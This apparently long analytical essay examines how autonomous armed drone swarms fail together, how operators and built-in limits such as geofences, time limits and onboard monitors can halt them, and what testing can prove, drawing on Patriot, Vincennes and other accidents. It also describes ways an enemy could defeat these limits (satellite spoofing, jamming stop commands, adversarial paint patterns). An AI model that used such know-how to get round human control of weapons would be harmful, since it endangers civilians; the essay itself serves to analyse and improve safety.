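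In trials with formations of 20 robots, this design prevented intermittent faults from breaking up the formation, with few false alarms. But it assumes that the leader has no faults. If the leader of an armed swarm had a wrong map, both routes would deliver the same wrong information and the test would detect nothing.

False alarms can also disrupt a swarm. *Bugs with Features* (2025) describes simulations of 40 robots that alternate between moving and pausing, watch one another by camera and steer around any neighbour that is stuck. When the robots identified stuck neighbours perfectly, the group always settled into moving together, though less neatly as more robots got stuck. When detection was imperfect, two healthy robots that paused at the same moment could each mistake the other for a stuck one. The robots then avoided healthy neighbours, and the group split into several smaller ones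 that moved in different directions.

A drone swarm that split like this might still attack the right targets. But its operator would have several groups to watch, and one of them might be heading for a town.

### Whether people fail together too

Scharre argues that human error has a natural limit because different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions. He considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake. Drones running the same software lack this variety, so a flaw in it could lead all of them to make the same mistake.

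This argument is convincing for mistakes of recognition. If a thousand pilots each see a blurred shape that might be a man with a rifle, some will fire and others will wait. It is less convincing for mistakes in maps, orders and rumours, which soldiers also share. A gun crew given the wrong coordinates will shell the wrong village. Even so, a person can sometimes notice that a place doesn't look like the target in his orders, and a drone may not be able to.

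A swarm also removes the variety among human operators, because one person replaces hundreds of pilots. In Melbourne, one pilot's decision to launch exposed all 500 drones to the wind. The pilot was under pressure to launch because the harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, the client was waiting for an answer, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to see the show. The copilot, who outranked the pilot in the company, also said repeatedly that the conditions were suitable. If 500 people had each been flying one drone, many would have felt the same pressure, but some would probably have seen their drone struggling and brought it down.

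Drones can also fail together when a person approves each target. The operator can stop a software mistake, but if he misreads the map, he may approve a hundred wrong targets in a row. A second operator who checks the targets would help only if he used different information.

### Mixing the drones

If identical drones fail together, an army could buy different ones. Suppose it divides its 1,000 drones into four groups of 250, each with software from a different company, and each version independently has a shared failure once in 10,000 launches. At least one group would then fail about once in 2,500 launches, but two groups would fail together only about once in 17 million. The average number of drones that fail per launch would be the same as before.

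Diversity makes the largest accidents rarer but smaller ones more common. This lowers the risk of thousands of deaths, but it may raise the risk of an accidental war, because 250 drones are more than enough to start one and there would be four times as many incidents of that size.

It also works less well than this calculation suggests. Four companies might train their recognition software on the same pictures, buy the same camera, or follow the same mistaken specification from the army. Different software also doesn't help when the fault is not in the software. If half of the shared failures in the original example came from weather, satellite signals or bad orders, all 1,000 drones would still fail together once in 20,000 launches. Mixing models from the company that made the Melbourne drones would not have helped either, because all of those models had the same wind limit.

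Mixing drones from different makers can also create faults, because the drones have to understand one another's messages. For example, one drone might report its height above the ground and another might read it as height above sea level.

### Updating and launching in stages

An army can also update its drones in stages. If the army in the rooftop example had updated only 250 of its 5,000 drones and waited a day, those 250 would have attacked on the first evening and killed about 125 people instead of 2,500. That would still have been a disaster, but the army could then have withheld the update from the rest.

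The delay helps only if the fault appears before the other drones receive the update. A waiting period would have revealed the flaw in the F-22s only if it had included a flight across the date line. In war, an army may also need to update all its drones within hours, for instance because the enemy finds a new way to jam them. While the update is spreading, the swarm runs two versions of the software, which may not work well together.

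The Melbourne operator now applies the same principle to launches, sending up a single drone to measure the wind before a show. Its wind plan already allowed for such a flight in 2023, but the crew did not know this. The ATSB thinks a test drone would very probably have met the same wind as the swarm. An army could likewise send a few drones ahead to see how they behave, but this would give the enemy some warning and reveal only the faults that those drones happened to trigger.

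### Control without a leader

Supporters of distributed control reply that a swarm without a central planner is built to tolerate failures. Simulations support this claim for the loss of individual members. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) gave groups of 5, 10 and 20 simulated robots 15 minutes to collect resources, with faulty sensors or motors in 20%, 40% or 60% of the robots. The groups generally coped with individual failures. Some failures helped, because robots that broke down outside a narrow corridor left more room inside it. The groups did badly when too few working robots remained or when some of those robots depended on a broken one.

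A swarm can also reassign the work of its lost members. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), when some robots failed during a simulated search-and-rescue mission, the rest redistributed the jobs of searching, relaying messages and responding. The paper presents these as representative tests and does not guarantee the same result in the worst case.

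These results show that a swarm can keep working after losing members, but this doesn't ensure that it is doing the right thing. Reassigning a lost drone's target can keep a mistaken attack going, as in the school-bus example. Distributed control therefore mainly protects the army against a swarm that stops working, and does little to protect bystanders from a swarm that works as designed but has the wrong information.

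For them, putting different systems inside each drone may help more. A drone could check its satellite position against what its camera sees, or attack only when two separate recognition programs agree. Suppose each program has a one-in-10,000 chance of mistaking a particular bus for a troop carrier. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 100 million cases. But if the second program also made a tenth of the first one's mistakes, both would be wrong once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often. The drone would also miss some real targets when the programs disagreed, so an army in a hard fight would be tempted to switch the second one off.

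## Can people or built-in limits stop a failing swarm in time?

Even if every drone in a swarm has the same fault, the harm depends on how many attacks the swarm makes before a person or a built-in limit stops it. A person waiting for a signal can press a button about a quarter of a second after it comes. Stopping a failing swarm takes much longer, because the operator isn't waiting for a failure and has a lot to work out before acting.

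### Five steps to a halt

The time until someone corrects a failure, t in the formula above, is the sum of five delays:

t = notice + understand + decide + send + obey

How long an operator takes to notice a faulty drone depends on how many he is watching. If he checks each drone's video in turn for five seconds, he will reach one faulty drone among three after about 8 seconds on average. With 25 drones this takes about a minute, and with 500 it takes about 21 minutes, by which time most small drones would have landed or attacked. A fault in the whole swarm is easier to notice, since any drone he looks at will reveal it, but the harm also grows much faster. Automatic alerts help only with faults that the software can recognise, so they would miss a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and reports a successful attack on a troop carrier.

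Manufacturers are trying to increase the number of drones per operator. Janes reports that the British demonstration in April 2026 was a step from one controller per drone towards one operator supervising many. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes made the human's job harder. An operator with less to do loses track of what the machine is doing and then has to catch up in an emergency.

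Understanding a failure can take longer than noticing it. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded in 1970, but they and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the cause of their strange instrument readings, according to Scharre. In a swarm, the misbehaving drone may also have picked up its error from another drone. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article about the Australian Army's plans to combine soldiers and robots, notes that checking whether information is reliable can take seconds or minutes, which may be too slow in combat.

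An operator doesn't have to find the cause of a problem before he halts the swarm. But in battle he can't safely halt it whenever something looks odd, because his own troops may be counting on the attack, and halting a healthy swarm may get them killed.

The command then has to reach the drones, and each drone must check that it is genuine, or the enemy could send it too. Drones with the wrong codes will reject a real order to stop. Even a drone that authenticates the order may be unable to carry it out, like the Melbourne light-show drones that could not hold their position in the wind. The order may also come too late, because a drone flying at 80 km/h hits a target 200 metres away in nine seconds.

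The times in this table are invented, but they illustrate how the delays add up.

| Step | Clear radio link | Jammed, intermittent link |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Understand | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Decide | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Send | 5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Obey | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Total | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 7 minutes 40 seconds |

The earlier swarm of 500 single-use drones makes 20 attacks a minute and causes 0.6 casualties per attack on average. With a clear link, it makes 45 attacks and causes 27 casualties before it stops, compared with about 153 attacks and 92 casualties if the link is jammed. If the same swarm makes 200 attacks a minute, even a clear link allows 450 attacks and 270 casualties, only 30 fewer casualties than if nobody had intervened.

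### What happened in past accidents

Armed forces have used highly automated weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down aircraft and missiles. The American Patriot system finds targets by radar, identifies them by computer and launches missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

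The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were based on such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, so they were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado should have responded to an electronic identification signal, but its equipment had a fault that the airmen did not know about.

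The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The person who approved the launch therefore knew little beyond what the computer showed him.

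After this accident, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. Scharre writes that on 2 April a battery's radar falsely showed an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was in automatic mode and fired immediately. The missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. The operator either did not know about the automatic mode or had forgotten it, so despite the new precaution, a single switch caused a launch he may not have intended.

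The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles because it had engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The panel concluded that largely automatic operation, which suits a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for these conditions, and called for more operator control.

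Better control also requires practice. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, which led a general to request a study of human performance that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied."

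In an older and much deadlier accident, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. US Navy investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They thought that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data.

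The South African accident had a mechanical cause. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at the Lohatla training ground swung round during an exercise and fired at the soldiers beside it, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen. Early press reports suggested a computer fault and said the gun had emptied its magazines. Later accounts describe a single burst that lasted a fraction of a second. The defence minister said the inquiry had blamed a small sheared pin.

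| Accident | Deaths | Time to intervene | What went wrong | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Under 4 minutes | Human error: the crew misread correct data | The attack was complete |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | About 1 minute | Malfunction: the computer misidentified the aircraft, and the crew accepted its answer | The attack was complete |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Practically none after the switch to "ready" | Malfunction and human error: a false radar track and a misunderstood mode | The attack was complete |
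| South African gun, 2007 | 9 | A fraction of a second | Malfunction: a mechanical part broke | The burst ended |

Nobody managed to stop any of these weapons once they had fired. But these cases underrepresent operators' successes, because when an operator rejects a wrong target in time, nothing crashes and there is usually no inquiry. The weapons attacked only once or in a single burst, whereas a failing swarm could go on attacking for many minutes. People may therefore be able to prevent many of the swarm's later mistakes even if they are too late to prevent the first.

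The Tornado case suggests a simple safeguard of making the weapon wait before it attacks. If a drone had to watch a target for ten seconds first, it might see a supposed troop carrier stop and let children off. But waiting gives a real enemy time to hide or shoot back, and a Patriot crew that waits to see whether a real anti-radiation missile changes course may die.

### The missing radio link

Armies make drones autonomous partly so that they can fight when the enemy jams the radio, but the same jamming blocks any command to stop.

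Instead of relying on an order to stop, the army could design the drones to stop attacking unless they regularly receive permission to continue. If each permission lasts five minutes, the slower swarm can make at most 100 more attacks after losing contact, which would cause about 60 casualties. If each lasts 30 seconds, the swarm can make at most ten more attacks and cause about six casualties, but the enemy could then stop a healthy swarm by jamming it for half a minute. Shortening the permission reduces the harm from a failure, but it also reduces how long the army can keep fighting without contact.

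A compromise is to let drones that lose contact finish attacking the targets a person has approved, but not choose new ones. The approved list then limits the number of attacks. The drones might still attack the wrong object because targets move. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout, describes software that sends a drone to its target's last known position if it loses sight of the target. The drone then searches, and resumes the attack once it detects the target again with enough confidence. If the approved lorry has driven off and a similar one has parked nearby, the drone could pursue the second lorry.

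An army could also use a link that is harder to jam. A drone on a fibre-optic cable will receive a stop command even if the enemy jams the radio, and armies in Ukraine already fly many such drones. But a swarm would need hundreds of cables, which could tangle or snap. Drones could instead pass a stop command to one another over short distances, where jamming is less effective. Scaleout's drones already store data when they lose contact and exchange it when the link returns. A stop command sent this way would reach some drones late and might never reach the one that had strayed furthest.

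### Limits that need no radio link

The Swedish drone mentioned earlier, whose test was reported in September 2026, worked under limits that people had set in advance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick*, BAE Systems Bofors ran the test as part of its Winter Demo 2026, with software from Scaleout. After someone pressed a button to start the mission, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The flight took less than 320 seconds.

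Amir's headline says the drone relied on a map people had drawn, while Tom's Hardware refers more generally to parameters people had set. Such limits can keep a drone away from a village even if it can't recognise a house. A pilot also stood by to intervene during the test. He had less than about two minutes between the end of the search and the end of the mission, which is manageable with one drone but not with 500. The drone did not need a radio link, so an army could fly the same mission where no pilot could intervene.

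**Permitted areas.** A geofence is a boundary set in software that the drone must not cross. It works only if the drone calculates its position correctly. Suppose the boundary is 300 metres short of a village and an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals that shift the drone's calculated position by 500 metres. The drone can then fly 200 metres into the village while its computer still places it inside the permitted area. The map may also be wrong, as in the rooftop example, or out of date because refugees have moved in since it was drawn.

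The drone also has to know where its target is. Scaleout's software estimates this from a single camera, using the known size of each type of vehicle:

distance = focal length × assumed size ÷ size in the image

If the software mistakes a car for a lorry twice its size, it will estimate twice the true distance. A car 400 metres away, outside the permitted area, could then seem to be 800 metres away and inside it. Scaleout reports that averaging many images reduced the error to one or two metres in field tests. But averaging doesn't help if the software assumes the wrong size every time. The error shrinks as the drone approaches, so a second check just before the attack would probably catch it.

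A time limit is simpler than a geofence and harder for an enemy to spoof. It can still fail if a restart resets the countdown. If the drone gets the time from the same satellites that give its position, one false satellite signal could defeat both the time limit and the geofence. A time limit also does little to stop a fast swarm. At 200 attacks a minute, a swarm of 500 drones would be used up before a three-minute limit expired.

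**Restricted targets.** A designer can allow a drone to attack only tanks or radars, but how well this limit works depends on how the target is defined. Patriot had such a limit for its self-defence role, and the Tornado met the criteria. Narrower criteria would have protected the aircraft but might have missed an unfamiliar missile.

Late arming keeps a fuse safe until the drone has flown a certain distance or come close to its assigned target. This protects the launch crew and the people under the flight path, but not the people at the destination. If the target's coordinates are wrong, the fuse will still arm at the wrong location.

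An onboard monitor is a small, separate program that checks the main software's commands and overrides any that break a rule. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes control when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. A drone's monitor could enforce a boundary, a time limit or a maximum number of shots. But checking whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground is much easier than checking whether a target is a civilian. A monitor that had to recognise civilians would need complicated recognition software of its own, with similar weaknesses. Any monitor also needs its own sensors, because if it uses the same false position as the main software, it will not catch the error.

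These limits can also conflict. A drone that loses its radio link may be programmed to fly home, but it can't do so if the jammer that cut the link has also blocked its satellite signal. *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes* (Revill, 2016) studied this kind of problem in a simulated search-and-rescue swarm. It modelled seven failures, including lost radio contact, lost satellite positioning and a breached geofence, and used a program to generate every sequence of events the model allowed.

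He first planned for a drone that lost satellite positioning to reduce power and try to land. After modelling other failures, he had the drone try to reconnect first, as it already did when it lost contact with its payload. He also had to rank the failures so that a drone with several at once would respond to the most important one. Landing is usually a safe last resort for a rescue drone, but an armed drone that lands in a street leaves a live explosive there.

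### Promised and observed reliability

Landmines and cluster munitions offer the best evidence on how reliably a weapon disables itself. Many modern mines have a device that detonates them after a set time. Some also deactivate themselves, usually when the fuse's battery runs down. A 1996 international agreement, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires both features in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At most 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If 10% do fail to self-destruct, self-deactivation must therefore disable at least 99% of those.

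Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which have a self-destruct device in case they don't explode on impact. In both cases below, far more of the weapons remained unexploded than the armed forces or manufacturers had promised.

| Weapon | Promised | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| American scatterable mines, Gulf War, 1991 | About 1 dud in 10,000, or roughly 12 of the 118,000 mines used | Nearly 2,000 duds in one of seven clearance sectors in Kuwait |
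| M85 bomblets, Lebanon, 2006 | About 1% | About 10% |

The figures for the mines come from a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, and the observed rate for the M85 comes from a 2007 analysis for Norwegian People's Aid. Even if only those roughly 2,000 mines failed, the failure rate was about 1.7%, more than 150 times the promised rate. The count doesn't separate mines with faulty self-destruct devices from those that never armed properly, but people clearing the land had to treat both as dangerous.

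Testers usually use carefully prepared munitions on suitable ground, but in war munitions may spend years in storage and then land in mud, trees or soft soil. Drones will face similar differences, so a manufacturer's claimed failure rate of 1% deserves some suspicion. If 100 drones from a swarm came down without attacking, that rate would leave one live charge on the ground, while a 10% rate would leave ten.

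The comparison is weaker in other respects. A bomblet whose self-destruct device fails lies still until someone disturbs it, but a drone whose time limit fails may keep looking for targets. Unlike a cheap bomblet, a drone can also test its own electronics before take-off and report a fault. Bomblets often fail individually because each lands differently, whereas a software error in a time limit could affect every drone in the swarm.

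The mine's backup, a battery that runs down and disables it, is a better model for drones than the self-destruct device. Self-destruction requires a clock, a detonator and a power source to work at the right moment, but a battery runs down even if other parts fail. Engineers could design a drone's fuse on the same principle, so that it stays armed only while a monitor keeps sending it a signal. If the monitor crashed, the fuse would become safe. The drone would then be useless even if the rest of it was working properly, which an army might accept in peacetime but not in a desperate battle.

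### What the Red Cross limits would bound

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also proposed allowing their use only where there are no civilians, and requiring that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. It did not propose specific numbers.

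Several of these limits correspond to terms in the formula. If T is the maximum duration in minutes and K is the maximum number of attacks, the worst case, in which every attack hits a wrong target, becomes:

harm = min(N × m, r × T, K) × c

Without limits, the slower swarm of 500 could cause 750 casualties at worst. A ten-minute limit would reduce this to 300 casualties from 200 attacks, and a limit of 50 attacks would reduce it to 75. The limit on area would lower c, the number of casualties per attack, just as a short range does. The ban on targeting people would rule out the rooftop swarm as described, but not the version that mistook buses for armoured vehicles.

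These figures hold only if the limits work. A limit on the number of attacks is harder to enforce in a swarm than in a single aircraft. Each single-use drone attacks only once, so the drones would have to keep a shared count, which jamming could interrupt. The army can avoid this problem by launching 50 drones instead of 500. A software fault can't make the other 450 attack if they are still in their boxes without batteries or warheads. But launching fewer drones gives up much of the advantage of a swarm.

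Even strict limits on scale would do little to prevent an accidental war. In the strait example, six drones attacked one boat within a few seconds, so a rule that allowed 50 attacks in ten minutes would not have saved the twelve sailors or made the strike look less deliberate. Keeping armed swarms out of the strait during the crisis would have prevented the attack, but a navy that expects to fight there is unlikely to agree to that.

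## What can testing show before a swarm is used?

A time limit or stop command reduces the harm from a malfunction only if it works, and an army has to find that out before it launches hundreds of armed drones. Tests are good at revealing common faults. If one flight in ten goes wrong, thirty test flights will very probably expose the problem. But the failures that could kill hundreds of people or start a war may happen only once in thousands of launches, so a normal test programme will usually miss them.

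### What a clean record proves

Suppose a swarm flies n independent tests without a dangerous failure. If the true chance of such a failure is p per flight, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean record became a 5% fluke. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were higher, at least 95% of such test programmes would have seen a failure. After 300 clean flights, the army still can't rule out a failure rate of 1% per flight. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean flights.

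The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a swarm that fails as a whole once in 10,000 launches.

| Clean launches | 95% upper limit per launch | Time at one launch a day | Chance that this many launches would reveal the one-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1 month | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 10 months | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 years | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 82 years | 95% |
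| 3 million | 0.0001% | 8,200 years | Practically 100% |

One failure in n flights raises the upper limit to about 4.7 ÷ n. Engineers would normally fix the fault, but the repaired software is a new version, so strictly speaking its test record starts again at zero.

How many tests are enough depends on how much risk a government will accept, and testing can't determine that. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that societies should set limits on acceptable risk through democratic debate, as they did for nuclear power, and not leave them to the companies that build AI. They write mainly about general-purpose AI models in military systems, but their distinction between individual and societal risk also matters for swarms. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying in a given year, while societal risk is the chance of a single event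 that kills many people. If a swarm rarely fails but all its drones fail together when it does, the individual risk can be low even though the societal risk is high.

Suppose a government decides that a swarm launched daily may fail as a whole no more than once in ten years, or once in 3,650 launches. Demonstrating this takes about 11,000 test launches without such a failure. With 500 single-use drones at $500 each, the tests would use up about 5.5 million drones and cost $2.7 billion. Unarmed drones that land and fly again would be much cheaper, but at one launch a day the tests would still take 30 years.

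### A thousand drones are not a thousand tests

A manufacturer might hope to save time by counting individual drone flights instead of launches. Launching 1,000 drones 300 times gives 300,000 drone flights, and if none fail, this seems to show that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 flights.

Counting each drone as a separate trial is fair for faults that affect drones one at a time, such as a cracked propeller. But for a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in the software they all run, the 1,000 drones in one launch reveal little more than one drone would, because they all meet much the same conditions. Counting them separately would overstate the manufacturer's evidence a thousandfold. It has only about 300 independent trials, so the whole swarm could still fail once in 100 launches.

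If 300 launches all take place over one dry test range in the same fortnight, they may amount to fewer than 300 independent trials, because they mostly repeat the same conditions. The F-22 had a fault that appeared when aircraft crossed the International Date Line, and no number of flights over Virginia would have revealed it. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, says six aircraft were involved in that incident, while Scharre says eight. Wood imagines a manufacturer that knows about the flaw and keeps its aircraft away from the date line. Its tests would show no failures, and the flaw would appear only when the aircraft had to fight there.

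### Conditions that tests leave out

Suppose ten things affect how a drone behaves, including the light, the weather, the terrain and the strength of the radio signal, and each has five settings. That makes nearly ten million combinations, and trying each once, at one flight a minute, would take more than 18 years. A sensible way to begin is to cover every pair of settings, which takes fewer than 100 well-chosen flights. But testers may then miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings combine, and they will miss one that depends on a condition nobody listed.

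Some faults appear only in large swarms. If every drone has to update every other drone separately, a swarm of 25 sends 600 messages per round and a swarm of 500 sends almost 250,000. A network that works well with 25 drones might deliver messages late with 500, so that drones act on positions their neighbours have already left. Better network design can reduce the traffic, but testers have to fly the full number to confirm that it works.

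Full-size trials are also dangerous if the drones are armed, so testers use small groups, inflatable tanks or chalk. They can't directly test for the most important mistake, an attack on civilians, because that would mean flying live weapons over a busy street. They can use dummies, recorded video or unarmed drones that only report what they would have attacked, but people under attack run, hide and carry their wounded, and volunteers on a test range may not behave the same way.

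The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that conditions in war resemble a random sample of those in the tests, but an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested. Suppose a certain painted pattern makes the software mistake a lorry for a tank, and a drone meets that pattern by chance once in a million flights. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every lorry in a town and then accuse the drones' owner of massacring civilians. Wood therefore writes that testing military systems is never really complete. An army can hire people to attack its own swarm before the enemy does. They may find serious flaws, but if they find none, the army still can't work out a failure rate, because the enemy may be more inventive.

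Each software update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A small change may affect only the colour of a warning light or alter how every drone chooses targets, and it isn't always obvious which. Under a Pentagon rule in force since 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reviewers will catch some errors, but the earlier flight tests will still have been of an older version.

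A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed later that month deals with the same problem for defences against drones, but does not apply to attack swarms. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. The rule prevents pointless duplication, but someone has to recognise which changes are material.

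### What simulation adds

Computers can simulate missions that an army cannot fly as tests. If a simulated flight lasts 15 minutes and 1,000 computers each run one at a time, three million flights take about a month. The flights can include thousands of drones, storms and crowds, and nobody gets hurt when one goes wrong. That is enough flights to test a swarm against the one-in-a-million limit, but the result holds only for the conditions simulated. For example, a simulator that left out the International Date Line would have missed the software fault that F-22s had when they crossed it.

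Simulation and reality can differ a lot. In 2020, software beat a human fighter pilot in all five simulated dogfights of a contest sponsored by the Pentagon research agency DARPA, according to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. The software was given its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from imperfect sensors. DARPA later flew AI pilots in a modified F-16, the X-62A, and in 2024 it reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The aircraft did fly safely against a crewed fighter, so simulation was a useful start, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself. In the Undark article, RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls current AI systems "brittle and unreliable" and says that people can't always predict their effects in complex surroundings.

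Engineers can reduce this gap by simulating a flight before making it with real drones, then comparing the results. If 25 real drones drift apart much more than the simulated ones did, the model is wrong. If the two agree, the engineers have more reason to trust the simulator for 25 drones in similar weather, but they still have to extrapolate to 500.

### Working through every sequence of events

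Random simulated flights may miss an unusual sequence of events. Revill's Naval Postgraduate School study of search-and-rescue drones instead used a modelling language called Monterey Phoenix to generate all the possible sequences. Revill had reason to look for failures early, because more than 400 American military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001, and radio links had dropped out in over a quarter of the worst crashes.

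Revill described the operator, the drones and their surroundings separately, each as a short list of events with alternatives. For example, a drone that detects an object either identifies a target and tracks it or dismisses the object and resumes the search. He added rules that connect the lists, such as that an operator assesses an object after a drone starts tracking it. The program generated every sequence of events that the rules allowed, up to a limit on the number of drones and repeated steps. Revill inserted seven failures one at a time, gave each a planned response, and read through the resulting sequences.

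In some of Revill's computer scenarios, a drone that was running low on fuel flew home just after finding a possible survivor. It had followed its instructions correctly, but they gave recovering the aircraft priority over helping the survivor. Revill added an option for the operator to keep the drone tracking until it ran out of fuel, and another to send a neighbouring drone to replace it. He also found two different versions of the instruction to fly home, a kind of contradiction that is much cheaper to find on a computer than in the air. After a geofence breach, a drone first erased its stored route in case the route had caused the breach, but after losing contact with its payload it flew home without erasing the route.

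The method relies on the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most errors in a large system also appear in a small version of it. Revill cites an earlier study by his adviser, Kristin Giammarco, who raised the limit from 3 to 20 in a different kind of model and found no new behaviour. There is little alternative to a small limit, because the number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of drones. If each drone can be healthy or have one of seven failures, three drones have 512 possible combinations and 20 drones have about a billion billion.

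The hypothesis is reasonable for contradictory instructions, since even one drone can reveal them. It is much less convincing for faults that depend on the number of drones. In the earlier example, where each drone copies the one ahead, few drones attacked out of turn in a short line, but many did in a long one. A list of possible sequences also does not show how often each would happen.

Revill left modelling the messages between drones to later research, so his model could not show one drone misleading another. It was also limited to events that somebody had thought to include. In a 2010 exercise he describes, a sea hawk attacked and disabled a small drone during a demonstration for senior officials. A model could show that danger only if it included wildlife.

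Models can contain mistakes too. In a thesis about rescue drones, the printed code for a drone that loses satellite positioning lacks the symbol that separates alternatives. Read literally, the code allows the drone to crash, then recover its signal and fly home. This may be only a copying error, and it does no harm in that thesis. A similar error in a model of an armed swarm could hide the sequence of events that testers most need to see.

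### Proof, monitors and staged fielding

For a small piece of software, engineers can sometimes replace testing with a mathematical proof. For example, they could prove that, whatever input a program receives, it passes on a command to attack only if the drone has been flying for less than ten minutes and is inside a permitted area. The proof covers cases that no tester imagined, which even three million flights can't do.

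The proof holds only if its assumptions are true, so it doesn't rule out failures caused by a slow clock, a false position or a second wire that lets the main software fire the weapon directly. It also takes a lot of work. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and depended on the hardware working correctly. A comparable proof that a drone will never attack a civilian is not feasible, because nobody can define mathematically what a civilian looks like in every possible camera image.

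Proof is therefore most useful for the onboard monitors described earlier, which enforce simple limits on complicated software. If engineers can prove that a drone will stop attacking after ten minutes, they don't need to know what its recognition software might do after that. They still have to test the sensors and switches the monitor relies on.

Monitors can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 300 trials show that the main software breaks a boundary in at most 1% of flights, and another 300 show that the monitor misses at most 1% of such breaches. Multiplying the two gives a limit of about one uncaught breach in 10,000 flights, which would take 30,000 flights without an uncaught breach to establish directly. But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor works as well in the flights where the main software fails. If one false satellite signal can make both fail, the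 600 trials support only a much weaker limit.

Staged fielding limits the harm a swarm can do while evidence about its safety accumulates, instead of trying to prove it safe beforehand. An army could first use ten single-use drones at a time, then 50, then 500. At the 1.5 casualties per hit assumed earlier, the worst failure would cause 15 casualties in the first stage and 750 in the last. Unlike a simulation, these launches take place in real weather against a real enemy.

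The evidence from each stage applies only to swarms of about that size. Three hundred launches of ten drones without a shared failure would suggest that such failures occur in at most 1% of launches at that size, but wouldn't rule out a fault that appears only when 500 drones crowd one radio channel. The army would have to treat each increase in swarm size as a new trial. It would also need to check what the drones hit rather than rely on their reports.

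### Failures in recent tests

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal and other outlets reported a series of failures at Anduril, an American weapons company. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* collects these reports, but software wrote its summaries, so the details may contain errors. Anduril's Altius attack drones crashed twice during US military tests, and one reportedly fell 8,000 feet. Uncrewed boats stopped responding to commands during a naval exercise and became a hazard to other vessels. A counter-drone system caused a large fire. Ukrainian forces reportedly stopped using some of the company's drones because they crashed, missed their targets and were vulnerable to jamming.

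The summaries mention damaged property and a military warning of possible loss of life, but no deaths or injuries. Anduril replied that failures are part of developing new weapons. This is a fair answer for the crashes on test ranges, since armies hold tests to find such faults. It is less persuasive for the drones in Ukraine, which failed after soldiers had begun to rely on them.

These reports don't provide a failure rate because they don't include the number of successful tests. None of them describes a drone that attacked the wrong people. The boats are the most relevant case for a swarm, since several machines with related software stopped following commands during the same exercise. The boats were unarmed, as far as the summaries show, and they came to a halt.

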